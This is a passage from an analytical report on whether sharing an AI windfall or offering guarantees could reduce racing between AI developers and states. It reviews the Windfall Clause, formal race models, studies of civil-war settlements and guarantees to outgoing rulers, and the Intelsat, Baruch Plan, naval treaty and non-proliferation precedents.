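O'Keefe and colleagues had in mind mainly private companies that might one day earn such sums. They expected companies to sign while a windfall still seemed remote, because the promise would cost little, but warned that a company with a clear prospect of a windfall would be less willing. On their figures, a 1% chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 costs about $650 million today. In return, signing might earn a company public goodwill, make it easier to recruit researchers, and reduce its risk of expropriation.

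Unlike Tan's S, the clause would send the money to a separate body to spend for the common good, so the losing competitor would benefit only as one among many. The amounts are also too small. Even if every dollar went to the loser, the brackets would yield a 44% share only if the winner's profits exceeded 57% of world output.

No major AI company had signed a windfall clause by the start of 2025. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause* (2020) gave it a 1% chance, and the question resolved No in February 2025. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* argues that the law offers no satisfactory remedy if a developer breaks the pledge. It comes from a project, shelved in 2023, that was meant to study seven common-law jurisdictions. One offshoot of the idea is a proposed trust that would hold windfall donations on behalf of all humanity. Foresight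 Institute's *Windfall Trust* describes a plan to pay a basic income from it, starting with the poorest people.

### Doubts about payment

In Tan's model, a state that sees only a 50% chance of receiving a half share should count it as a quarter. The trigger in the example, which would never be reached if the half share were certain, then falls to 2.5. An equal split would delay deployment until the two states together break even only if they thought the winner was at least 89% likely to pay.

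*Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause* quotes a 2020 critique by Leike, who later co-led OpenAI's Superalignment safety team. He pointed out that a company with annual profits of $11 trillion could rationally spend up to $10 trillion to escape the Windfall Clause for one year. If the drafters had spent $10 million on making it watertight, the company could outspend them a million to one. He doubted that courts had ever handled a case with a ratio much above a thousand to one. In the "McLibel" case, two campaigners with about £30,000 lost to McDonald's, which spent several million dollars.

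A commenter replied that legal spending has diminishing returns, because after a certain point the outcome depends on the evidence and the judge. This is a good objection to Leike's arithmetic, but it holds only if the company fights solely in court. O'Keefe and colleagues list other tactics, including bribing or threatening judges and lawmakers. They suggest defences such as giving the recipients an ownership stake in the company and access to any AI that would help the company win in court.

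### Control that nobody can share

Tan measures the prize in money, but he expects the loser's share to be close to zero because the winner would dominate its rival militarily and politically. A payment would not change that dominance. Suppose half the value of AGI to a state is money and the other half is control, which goes entirely to the winner. Splitting the money equally would then raise the trigger in the example only from 1.25 to 2.5. To remove the incentive to pre-empt, the winner would have to give the loser all the money.

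The Windfall Clause is designed to leave control with the company. O'Keefe and colleagues consider paying recipients in shares, but recommend non-voting ones. A state worried about being dominated would want a veto, joint custody of the systems or a say in how they are used, and these rights are harder to divide and enforce than a share of income.

### More competitors

Tan asserts without derivation that his result holds for more than two players. The loss from disaster would still cancel, but the winner would have to give away more of the prize. If one winner gives the same share S to each of n − 1 losers, the trigger becomes I / ((1 − nS)π), and the incentive to pre-empt disappears when S reaches 1/n. Among five competitors, the winner would have to give away 80% of the prize instead of 50%. Giving away less than that would also raise the trigger less than it does with two players. If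 the winner gave up 40% in total, the trigger in the example would be 6.25 with one loser but only 2.5 with four. Each share would also reward a competitor for having raced, which might attract more entrants.

### Disagreement about safety

Each competitor may believe its own system is safer than its rival's. Leading then has an extra benefit, D(π_self − π_rival), which Tan calls the saviour premium. He thinks public statements by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, xAI's Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman follow this logic.

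Suppose a state in the example estimates that it has an 80% chance of building a safe system and its rival has a 75% chance. The premium is 20 × 0.05 = 1, which covers the whole cost of deployment, so the state would deploy AGI of any positive value. Tan works out this case only for S = 0, but the premium does not depend on how the two states divide the prize, and the state would still deploy under an equal split.

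Sharing can still work if the disagreement is small. If the gap is two percentage points, an equal split raises the trigger from 0.75 to 60. Joint safety tests that narrow the gap might therefore help more than a larger payment, particularly between rivals who both take the risk of disaster seriously but distrust each other's engineers.

### An earlier model, from 2013

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which predates Tan's work, models a race in which teams choose how careful to be rather than when to deploy. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its system causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A parameter e, for enmity, measures how much teams mind losing. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and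 at e = 0 teams do not care who wins.

If all capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to 1. The risk of disaster restrains these teams, because a team that cuts safety to overtake its rival makes a disaster more likely. But it has no effect in Tan's model, because there the risk is the same whoever goes first.

A guaranteed share lowers enmity (e), which is 0.5 if the loser receives half as much as the winner keeps. With two teams, μ = 1 and publicly known capabilities, the risk of disaster is 67% if the loser gets nothing, 63% if it gets a tenth of the prize and 42% if it gets a third. An equal split removes the risk. A token share is therefore nearly useless in two quite different models. Armstrong and colleagues also found that if no team knows any team's capability, the risk when the loser gets nothing falls from 67% to 50%. This suggests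 that pause agreements could increase the danger if they rely on inspectors to reveal who is ahead.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added the clause to this model. The money goes to good causes that the competitors value to some degree, and the pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs, so nobody loses by signing first. In their main example, with two companies, μ = 2 and e = 0.5, both gain from pledging the entire windfall as long as they consider the donations no more than 40% as bad as a disaster. Signing becomes more attractive with more competitors because the race is more dangerous.

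Bova and colleagues call the pledge credible because companies would rarely want to withdraw once they learned who was ahead. This argument covers withdrawal during the race, but they acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. Even during the race, a leader so far ahead that it can already take full safety precautions without losing its lead gains nothing from the pledge and gives up part of its prize, so it would need some other reason to sign.

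## Comparative studies of guarantees to outgoing rulers

The race models assume that the winner keeps its promises. Political scientists have studied how often new rulers keep their promises to old ones, mostly by comparing civil wars and transitions to democracy. Settlements often break down. Caplan (2017), in *Why Peace Endures*, found that of the 105 countries that had a civil war between 1945 and 2013, 59 saw violence break out again after the parties had made peace.

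### Outside protection in civil wars

Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, asked why 55% of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 ended in a negotiated settlement but only 20% of civil wars did. She argues that civil wars have a harsher commitment problem. Countries that make peace keep their armies, so a country whose enemy cheats is not much worse off than before the treaty. A government and its rebels have to merge their forces into one army, and each loses the ability to defend itself in the process. Disarming in small, matched steps only postpones the moment when one side could safely attack the other. The two sides may therefore keep fighting even after they have agreed on everything they were fighting about.

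Walter tested this on the 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990 and had at least 1,000 battle deaths a year. She counted a war as settled only if the peace lasted five years. An outside guarantee could be anything from a foreign leader's public promise to intervene to a force of 10,000 soldiers or more. All six wars with a guarantee ended in a lasting settlement. So did two of the other 35, in Colombia and Yemen, where the rivals had no organised armies of their own to disband.

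In 24 of those 35 wars the two sides never held serious talks, which exaggerates the gap. Among the 17 wars with serious talks, a lasting settlement followed in all six that had a guarantee and in two of the 11 that did not. If guarantees made no difference and outsiders had spread them at random over the 17 wars, the odds that all six would go to wars with a lasting settlement would be about 1 in 440. Luck is therefore a poor explanation, but outsiders do not choose at random which wars get a guarantee.

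Some of Walter's coding choices also favor her result. She counts Sudan's 1972 settlement as guaranteed, although the guarantee was little more than the Ethiopian emperor's personal word that returning rebels would be safe. Chad's accord of August 1979 provided for a neutral force from Guinea, Benin and Congo, which did not arrive on schedule, and the settlement collapsed. Walter lists Chad among the wars without a guarantee. If it were counted as guaranteed, six of seven guaranteed negotiations would have succeeded, against two of ten without a guarantee. She also counts Lebanon's 1976 settlement as a success, although historians usually date that civil war from 1975 to 1990. The gap is still large after these corrections, but her claim that guaranteed negotiations always succeeded is too strong.

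Her cases also bear on whether guarantees win consent in the first place. During Nigeria's civil war, the government offered the Ibo rebels an amnesty, a fair share of federal jobs and mostly Ibo police in their own areas. No outside power guaranteed the offer, and the rebels fought on until they lost. In Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, Robert Mugabe's Patriotic Front signed the 1979 Lancaster House agreement only after Britain agreed to send 1,200 Commonwealth soldiers and keep them there until a new government was in place.

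*Committing to Peace* (Walter 2002) extended the data to wars that began by 1992. In this larger set, 62% of negotiations produced a signed bargain, but the parties never carried out almost half of these bargains. Whether parties signed and carried out a deal depended most on outside protection during disarmament and on written guarantees of political, military or territorial power.

Outside backing and power-sharing partly substituted for each other. Sudan's agreement could rely on an emperor's word because it gave the South its own regional government, enough tax revenue to run it, and half the officers and soldiers in the army's southern command. Lebanon's 1958 deal offered little beyond a four-man coalition cabinet, but 14,000 American troops backed it.

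### Promises of shared power

*Institutionalizing Peace* (Hartzell and Hoddie 2003) examines the written guarantees in the settlements of the 38 civil wars that ended through negotiation between 1945 and 1998. It sorts each settlement's terms into four types of power-sharing (political, territorial, military and economic) and uses survival analysis to estimate how a settlement's features affected how long peace lasted. The more types a settlement included, the more likely peace was to endure.

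The chief weakness is that the parties wrote these terms themselves. Rivals who already partly trusted each other could probably agree on more, and their peace might have lasted anyway. A companion study, *Civil War Settlements and the Implementation of Military Power-Sharing Arrangements* (Hoddie and Hartzell 2003), raises the same doubt. It found that among 16 agreements with military provisions, peace was more likely to last where the parties carried out those provisions in full. But a party that plans to fight again will stop merging its army first, so incomplete implementation may be an early symptom of war rather than a cause.

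Pospieszna and Schneider (2013) reached the opposite conclusion in *The Illusion of "Peace through Power-sharing"*. They found that the way a war ended largely determined whether the country adopted power-sharing, and that power-sharing did not prevent renewed conflict. Bormann and colleagues call the literature inconclusive or even contradictory. They distinguish between formal power-sharing rules and whether rival groups actually govern together, and F. W. de Klerk's time as deputy president illustrates the difference.

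### Constitutions that outgoing rulers left behind

Dictators who give up power face the same difficulty as rebels who give up their guns. In *Dealing with Dictators*, Albertus and Menaldo (2014) examined 113 transitions to democracy between 1875 and 2004 and recorded what happened to the last leader before each one. They define dictators broadly and include William Gladstone, who left office in 1885, when Britain did not yet meet their test of democracy. They counted a leader as punished if he suffered exile, prison or death within a year of losing office.

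In 54 cases the new democracy kept a constitution written under the old regime, and five of the outgoing leaders (9%) were punished. In the other 59 cases, 14 (24%) were punished. (The article prints 4% and 12%, which are shares of all 113 cases.) Using a probit regression, which estimates how each factor changes the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, Albertus and Menaldo estimated that an inherited constitution lowered the probability of punishment by 15 percentage points. The estimate rose to 19 points when they controlled for the leaders' records in international crises and wars.

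General Pinochet's constitution, which guided Chile's return to democracy in 1990, protected the outgoing regime. It gave the regime's allies Senate seats for life, tilted the electoral system in their favour and let the armed forces choose their own head.

Albertus and Menaldo give several reasons why a new majority would put up with a constitution that protects the old elite. Replacing it takes a broad coalition, which is hard to assemble. Officers and other holdovers from the old regime can see from the text when the government has violated it, and can resist together. A government that ignores one unwelcome clause also weakens its case for making others obey the rest. Meanwhile, the old elite can use its constitutional advantages to gain new ones, for instance by redrawing electoral districts.

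The constitution may not be what protects a former dictator, since one strong enough to impose it may also be strong enough to stay out of prison without it. To address this, Albertus and Menaldo looked at two features of the country, rather than of the ruler, that made an inherited constitution more likely: the age of the state and whether the old legislature had real power over the executive. An effective legislature raised the likelihood of an inherited constitution by 21 percentage points. The protective effect remained when they used only the variation in constitutions that these two features predicted.

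The method works only if the two features affect a former dictator's fate solely through the constitution. That is hard to believe, because a country with an old bureaucracy and a working legislature may be less likely to jail its former leaders whatever its constitution. Albertus and Menaldo reply that Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines was powerful but had no inherited constitution and went into exile, while the weak B. J. Habibie of Indonesia had one and stayed safe. These cases show that personal strength does not decide everything, but they do not rule out that the state itself matters. The numbers are also so small that two more punished leaders in the protected group would make the raw gap statistically insignificant.

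A more basic limit for judging transition guarantees is that every ruler in the sample had already left office. Muammar Gaddafi, whose refusal to leave Albertus and Menaldo discuss at length, is not among the 113. Their data are useful for judging whether protection lasts, but much less so for judging whether offering it persuades rulers to leave. The one-year window is also short, although they report that leaders with inherited constitutions also lived longer.

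Guarantees could protect their recipients too strongly. Using data from 1972 to 2008, Albertus and Menaldo (2013) found that democracy went with more income redistribution only where the old elite was weak during the transition, and that redistribution was greater where the new democracy wrote its own constitution. Their book *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy* describes protections such as legal immunities, appointed legislators and supermajority thresholds for changing the rules. If the founders of a joint AI project entrenched its first companies by such means, those companies might be impossible to remove, which is a good reason to insist on a sunset clause.

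### Amnesties that nobody could enforce

In Eastern Europe in 1989, communist rulers gave their opponents free elections in exchange for promises of amnesty that no institution could enforce. Many of the opposition parties that won nevertheless kept their word for a time. *Captured Commitments* (Nalepa 2010) attributes this to the informers the secret police had recruited inside the opposition. Opposition leaders did not know how many there were, so a new government that opened the files might ruin its own members. The outgoing communists knew more about what the files contained, so they could leave office with some confidence that the promises would be kept.

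Nalepa built a game-theoretic model of this bargain and illustrated it with Czechoslovakia, Poland and Hungary. Her book on the subject, *Skeletons in the closet* (2010), adds interviews with politicians, archival evidence and survey experiments. She explains behaviour in the three countries but does not estimate how much the secrets mattered relative to other factors, such as a wish for calm. Politicians are also unreliable witnesses to their own motives, particularly when they may have feared exposure.

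This kind of insurance weakens over time, because parties with no informers in their ranks can enter parliament and each leaked file lowers the value of the rest. Czechoslovakia passed a law screening officials for past collaboration in 1991, Hungary in 1994 and Poland in 1997. An amnesty of two to eight years may have been enough for elderly officials, but it would be a poor model for an incumbent that wants a lasting role.

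### Who gets a guarantee

All these comparisons suffer from a selection problem. Suppose that, without a guarantee, ten easy wars each have an 80% chance of lasting peace and ten hard ones each have a 20% chance. If outsiders guarantee eight of the easy wars and two of the hard ones, and the guarantees have no effect, 68% of the guaranteed settlements will last, against 32% of the others. If they instead guarantee two easy wars and eight hard ones, and each guarantee raises the chance of peace by 20 points, only 52% of the guaranteed settlements will last, against 68% of the others, so the guarantees will look harmful even though they helped.

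Walter reread her cases to check whether guarantees had only gone to deals that were bound to succeed. If so, she reasoned, parties who had agreed on the political terms should have gone ahead without asking for protection. In Uganda in December 1985, the government and the rebels agreed on a new national army and on how to divide the posts. Britain and Canada then declined to join the peacekeeping force, and nobody carried out the terms. This fits her theory, but Britain and Canada may have stayed away because they expected the deal to fail.

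There is better evidence that selection often works in the opposite direction. In *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?*, Fortna (2004) studied where peacekeepers go, then compared how long peace lasted with and without them. Fortna found that peacekeepers who come with the parties' consent tend to go to harder cases, and that peace still lasts longer where they are present. She could adjust only for observable differences, such as the number of deaths, and not for the parties' private intentions.

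Governments may likewise share power where they most expect trouble. *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War* criticises earlier studies for neglecting this, and finds that power-sharing works better than its reputation suggests once the analysis accounts for it.

Studies of inherited constitutions probably exaggerate their effect, because stronger rulers are better placed to write them. The evidence is strongest for outside protection of parties who have to disarm. AI agreements have the least chance of copying this kind of guarantee, at least between the leading states.

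### When guarantees held

Guarantees worked better when the incumbent kept some means of protecting itself. Zimbabwe's white minority received a fifth of the seats in the lower house and kept control of the air force. Its members also kept the right to British citizenship, so they could leave if things went badly. Nicaragua's Sandinistas kept command of the army after losing the 1990 election. Walter found that demands to disarm increased fear, and that parties who kept some visible weapons were more likely to carry out a treaty. Mugabe told an interviewer that he would rather have the army and let his opponent hold every seat in parliament than the reverse.

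None of the four main studies measures how quickly incumbents lost power. The closest evidence is that talks succeeded more often after a military stalemate. Albertus and Menaldo add that an old regime's informal strength, such as the threat of a coup, fades over the years, so its leaders try to convert it into legal rights while they still have it. A sudden collapse would not give them time to do this.

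Outside enforcers had to stay for peace to last. In Laos and Vietnam, fighting resumed soon after foreign forces withdrew. Walter argues that a guarantor is believable when it has its own interest in the outcome, enough force to punish whichever side cheats, and a visible commitment such as troops on the ground. It need not be neutral. Britain's sympathy for white Rhodesians seems to have reassured them.

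Courts and entrenched rules helped where new rulers had reasons to respect the law in general. The evidence on repeated dealings is the thinnest. The informers Nalepa studied gave each side leverage over the other, and South Africa's National Party had influence while the ANC needed its votes, but no study here isolates the effect of both sides expecting to need each other again.

| What helped guarantees hold | AI companies | Leading states |
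|---|---|---|
| The incumbent lost power slowly | Fails if a joint project takes the models and chips at once; a staged handover would help | Partly holds: a pause slows the shift, but a breakthrough on one side could upset it |
| The incumbent kept useful assets | Partly holds: cash and tradable shares last, but old models soon lose their value | Holds: a state keeps its territory, its armed forces and most of its engineers |
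| An outside power could punish a breach | Partly holds: another country could shelter a company's foreign assets, but not those at home | Fails: no third country could coerce the United States or China |
| Courts or entrenched law protected the promise | Partly holds: American courts can award money, but Chinese companies have little recourse against Beijing | Fails: no court can compel either state to comply |
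| The parties expected to need each other again | Partly holds: a joint project needs a company's staff at first, but can later hire them directly | Partly holds: trade and nuclear weapons give each a hold over the other, which a decisive AI lead might weaken |
| Refusing meant decline | Partly holds for companies that are falling behind or fear expropriation; fails for a confident leader | Fails for a state that expects to pull ahead |
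| A known successor made the promise | Partly holds: the home government makes it, but a later one may reverse it | Partly holds: Washington and Beijing know each other, but not who will lead when the promise falls due |

The lack of an enforcer matters less under some AI agreements than under others. Walter argues that wars between states are easier to settle than civil wars because each side keeps the means to defend itself. A pause agreement would similarly leave each country with its engineers, its data centres and a programme it could restart. If inspectors caught a violation early, the other side would have lost little more than time. A joint project that pooled models and chips in one place would be closer to merging two armies, except that only the members outside the host country would have disarmed. Those members would need the sort of protection that Walter found so important.

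### Rising incumbents and unknown successors

Most of the incumbents in these studies were under pressure. Walter found that longer and bloodier wars were more likely to end in a settlement, apparently because their toll drove the parties to start talking. She adds that no guarantee will end a war if one side prefers to keep fighting. Talks were less successful in wars with more deaths per month, though with only 17 cases the link was not statistically significant. She suggests this is because one side in such wars is often gaining ground quickly and has no reason to compromise.

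A company that expects its next model to widen its lead is in the position of an advancing army. The comparative record has almost no evidence on how to win the consent of such parties, because they rarely signed agreements.

An outgoing ruler also usually knew who would come next. The National Party was bargaining with the ANC, which had a good chance of winning the election and leaders who could commit its members. Even so, Albertus and Menaldo warn that democracy may bring in newcomers who took no part in the pact and have less reason to honour it. *Peace for Our Time* makes a similar point about civil wars, where power-sharing reduces violence among the signatories but not among armed groups left out.

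With AI, the party that eventually holds power may not exist yet. A joint project's future board has no members who can make promises today, and the governments that set it up will change. The strongest system might also come from a developer that never signed the agreement. A seat or veto granted by Washington, Beijing and today's leading companies would then depend on people who no longer have the power to honor it.

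## Case histories: what leading states were offered to accept limits

Most incumbents in those studies were losing power when they signed, but a few leading states have accepted, or offered to accept, limits on a technology or a weapon while still ahead. The satellite organisation Intelsat is the closest precedent for a joint AI project, because the United States had a long lead in a new commercial technology and still agreed to share it.

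### Intelsat's interim terms

In the early 1960s only the United States had developed and launched communications satellites. AT&T, which carried almost all international telephone calls from the US, told the federal regulator in 1960 that it planned its own satellite system. According to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025), the Kennedy administration wanted a global system, partly to win influence in the developing world, rather than an AT&T monopoly that served only rich countries. In 1962 Congress authorized the creation of a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), to build the global system with other nations.

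AT&T received a stake in Comsat. According to COMSAT (1978), Comsat sold 10 million shares at $20 each in June 1964, half to the public and half to 163 telephone and telegraph carriers. AT&T held 2,895,750 shares, about 29% of the company, until it sold them all in 1973. The carriers elected six of the 15 directors, the public shareholders elected six, and the president appointed three. The stake compensated AT&T for a lost opportunity, although Congress had given it little choice.

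The international terms followed in August 1964 and appear in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Governments signed one agreement, and the bodies they chose to run their part of the system, such as Comsat or the British Postmaster General, signed a second one covering finances. Each signatory had a quota that fixed its share of the costs, ownership and votes. The negotiators based the quotas on estimates of telephone traffic. The United States had 61%, Britain 8.4%, France and West Germany 6.1% each, and the Vatican 0.05%.

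Countries that joined later could take up to 17% of the total between them, and everyone else's quota would shrink in proportion. The American share could therefore fall no lower than 61 × 0.83, or 50.6%. (MacAskill and Hadshar put the starting share at 60.1%, probably a slip, since it would have allowed the United States to drop just below half.)

A committee of the larger signatories made ordinary decisions by a majority of votes cast, so Comsat could outvote all the others together. But 14 kinds of decision needed 12.5 votes more than the largest member held. They included the type of satellite, the budget, the launches, the prices and Comsat's fee. At the start the threshold was 73.5 votes and the other members had only 39 in all, so none of these decisions could pass without the United States.

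Washington also needed help from Europe, because it required 12.5 votes beyond its own, and Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5. But if the committee could not agree within 60 days on certain decisions about the first global system, the extra votes required fell to 8.5, the number those three countries held. Washington had insisted on including them as a counterweight to the Europeans, who negotiated as a bloc. In practice, the committee decided most matters unanimously.

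Comsat managed the system under the committee's general policies. It drafted the budgets, chose most of the contractors and operated the satellites. Foreign firms could expect work roughly in proportion to their countries' quotas, provided their bids matched the competition on quality, price and delivery. Members could use inventions from jointly funded work royalty-free, except those related to rockets, so the United States kept the only means of launching the shared satellites.

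In return, the other members got a promise that the terms would be renegotiated. The committee had to report by January 1969 on what should replace the interim terms, including the option of a permanent organisation with its own staff. The United States then had to call a conference within three months, and the members would aim to have new terms in force by January 1970. Those terms had to protect existing investments and give every member a say in general policy.

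This was weaker than a sunset clause, because the interim terms would stay in force until new ones replaced them. If the conference had failed, the United States would have kept its majority and Comsat would have remained the manager.

### Why Washington agreed

The US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964), written for a meeting with European governments in Rome that February, predicted that American bargaining power might well peak in the satellite system's early years, while the United States had a monopoly of rockets and satellite technology. European countries knew they could not compete for many years, so they would mainly want to be sure that the monopoly would end. The department thought the United States might have to give them assurances about the final organisation in return for their agreement to let Comsat manage the interim one.

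The paper is good evidence of motive because officials wrote it for their own delegation, not the public. It also shows that Washington was promising to negotiate about a permanent organisation while American thinking about it was "still not very far advanced".

Early control mattered because the most important decision, which type of satellite to use, came first. Geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, needed cheaper and simpler ground stations than the medium-altitude satellites that AT&T favoured. That suited poor countries and the American military. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that the United States could give up some influence later because it would already have made this choice.

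The United States could have built the satellite system alone and rented out channels, an option the State Department thought simpler and better for American control. But it needed other countries to accept ground stations and reserve radio frequencies for satellites. Foreign members also shared the cost, and Richard Colino, who later headed Intelsat, told the COMSAT History Project that international partners had been a source of revenue. A system that Washington imposed would also have been poor propaganda against the Soviet Union, which did not take up repeated invitations to discuss joining.

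The Europeans had considered threatening to build a rival system, but they had no rockets to launch one. A minority share and a promise of better terms later were worth more to them than renting American channels for several years.

### How the American share and Comsat's role declined

Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969. The United States opened the promised conference on schedule that February, but wanted to change little. According to *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, an American briefing paper, Washington had proposed an annual assembly with mainly review functions, a governing body of about the same size as the existing committee, and Comsat as manager "at least for the present".

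The talks on a permanent Intelsat took 27 months. Abbott Washburn, who led the American delegation in the last part of the talks, describes the bargaining in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985). Intelsat had 69 members when the conference began, and most of them wanted an international organisation instead of one that the United States dominated. A compromise package from Japan and Australia broke the deadlock in 1970, and the parties settled the remaining disputes in May 1971. The permanent organisation's founding agreement, INTELSAT (1971), took effect in February 1973.

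| | Interim terms, 1964 | Permanent terms, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American vote | 61%, and never less than about half | In proportion to use, up to 40% |
| American power to block important decisions | Complete | Needed the support of three other governors |
| Manager | Comsat, with no end date | Comsat for six more years, then Intelsat's own staff |
| Rival systems | Members aimed for a single global system | Allowed, after consultation |

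Under the rule in the second row, a substantive decision needed either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all the governors except three, however many votes they held. A member with 40% of the votes could block the first route alone, but needed three allies to block the second.

Comsat got a protected role for a fixed number of years, as the National Party had wanted in South Africa. Under its six-year contract, it ran the system's technical and operational work while a secretary general handled the rest of the management. The secretary general could observe Comsat's main contract negotiations but not take part in them, and could not supervise the company. A director general who could supervise it was to take office by the end of 1976, and Comsat was to hand over management in 1979.

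The director general then had to contract out as much technical work as practicable. Washburn remembered this as a promise of further work for Comsat, but the agreement mentioned only "one or more competent entities", which could be from any country or even owned by Intelsat.

Washburn told the COMSAT History Project that Comsat's managers accepted these terms because they saw that the organisation had to change. They also expected the American share of traffic to fall as more countries built ground stations. This only partly explains their decision, because Comsat could have refused to sign, and the interim terms would have kept the American vote above half whatever happened to the traffic.

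It probably gave way because the interim terms were a poor basis for growth. Members had to contribute only to the first $200 million of costs and could leave on three months' notice. The manager's customers also owned the ground stations, so it could not easily insist on terms they had come to resent.

Washburn, who was also proud of the agreement, gave his account 14 years later. He recalled that Comsat's chairman, James McCormack, had seemed to take the outcome as a personal defeat. Washburn's interviewer mentioned a senior diplomat's memoir, according to which it was unclear until the last moment whether Comsat would sign, but Washburn did not remember that.

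Europe also won the right to build regional satellites. A member planning a separate international system had to consult the Assembly, where each member state had one vote. The Assembly would judge whether the system would do Intelsat significant economic harm, but after long argument the negotiators agreed that its findings would only be recommendations.

A later letter from the US State Department described a disagreement over whether a proposal that fell short of a two-thirds majority counted as rejected. The answer affected Washington's assurances to the Europeans about what it would do after a negative finding. France and West Germany still needed an American rocket for their Symphonie satellite, which the United States launched in 1974 on condition that they not use it commercially.

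The United States later benefited from the rule's weakness. In 1983, according to Cowhey and Aronson's *The Great Satellite Shootout*, aspiring competitors began to challenge Intelsat and Comsat, led by Orion, a small American company with no satellites and no known customers. By 1985, American regulators had approved private systems. Washburn pointed out that Washington could go ahead even if the Assembly objected, because he and the other negotiators had left out sanctions.

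By 1996 Comsat's share of Intelsat had fallen to 19%, though it was still the largest, according to the GAO, the audit office of Congress. The United States still had leverage. In 1999 the US Senate considered a bill to deny Intelsat direct access to the American market until it became a private company. Intelsat became one in 2001, by which time competition and the end of the Cold War had removed most of Washington's reasons for supporting it.

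Washington kept its promise to renegotiate, and the 1964 position paper helps explain why. The United States expected to grow weaker relative to the countries it had made the promise to, the reverse of Fearon's model, in which the side making the promise grows stronger. MacAskill and Hadshar, who propose Intelsat as a model for a joint AI project, accept that the United States might be less willing to make the same trade if it expected its dominance in AI to increase.

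### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, the United States offered to give up its monopoly on the atomic bomb. Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Truman to represent the country, presented the plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, from uranium mining on, and would license and inspect the rest. The United States would then stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

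The order of these steps was the main difficulty. The United States would keep its bombs until the authority was working and had penalties in place for states that broke the rules. It would hand over its knowledge in stages, but Baruch set no dates. The Soviet Union would have to open its territory to inspectors and give up its bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. It would also lose its Security Council veto over those penalties.

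Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all stocks within three months, then work out controls. Moscow refused to give up the veto, which was its main protection in an organisation where the United States could usually count on a majority. That December the commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Further talks produced no agreement, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

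Historians disagree about whether the United States expected the Soviet Union to accept the plan. Some of Baruch's terms, especially the one on the veto, were stricter than those in the American report he based the plan on. The United States also tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, weeks after he presented it.

Even a sincere American offer would have been hard for the Soviet Union to accept. If it refused, it could expect to have its own bomb within a few years. If it accepted, it would get an American promise to disarm at an unstated date, with no fixed penalty for delay. Collateral might have made the promise more believable, but it is hard to think of anything the United States could have put up in 1946 that was worth as much to Moscow as a bomb.

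American officials also disagreed about how long their lead would last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need up to 20 years to build a bomb. The scientific advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant expected it to take three or four, which was about right.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships at great expense. In February 1922 they signed a treaty with France and Italy that limited the total tonnage of each navy's battleships and battlecruisers. The limits were 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The five countries scrapped many of these ships and, with a few exceptions, agreed not to build new ones for ten years.

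Japan had asked for 70% of the American tonnage and got 60%. In exchange, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications or naval bases on most of their islands in the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. This would give even a smaller Japanese fleet an advantage near home. Japan accepted a similar limit on several of its own island groups. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister, also argued that Japan could not win a building race against a much richer country, so a treaty that limited the Americans was better for Japan than the extra ships it had asked for.

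The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was to run until the end of 1936 and then continue unless a member had given two years' notice. It limited battleships but restricted only the size of cruisers, not their number, so competition moved to cruisers. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 closed part of that gap.

By then, officers who considered the ratio humiliating were gaining influence in Japan. After the other powers refused to give it an equal limit, Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty, which expired on schedule two years later.

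Japan then began work on the largest battleships ever built. In July 1940 Congress voted to enlarge the American fleet by about 70%. Japanese planners could see that their position would worsen each year, as in Fearon's model of a declining state, and in December 1941 Japan attacked. The American oil embargo was a more immediate cause, but Japan had given up a treaty that limited its stronger rival, and the balance soon moved against it as Katō had feared.

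### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five states as nuclear powers because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other state that joined promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections. In return, these states received access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

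Washington and Moscow first proposed a treaty of unlimited duration. Some states, including Italy and West Germany, did not want to bind themselves permanently on these terms, so the negotiators agreed on 25 years. After that, a conference of the parties would decide by majority vote whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. This gave the states without nuclear weapons some leverage, because the nuclear powers had the most to lose if the treaty ended.

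The 1995 conference in New York extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote. South Africa helped draft the package that made this possible. In exchange, the nuclear powers agreed to more thorough reviews every five years and to finish a treaty banning nuclear tests by 1996. They also backed a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons.

Negotiators finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on time, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999 and it has never come into force. The Non-Proliferation Treaty review conferences of 2005, 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document.

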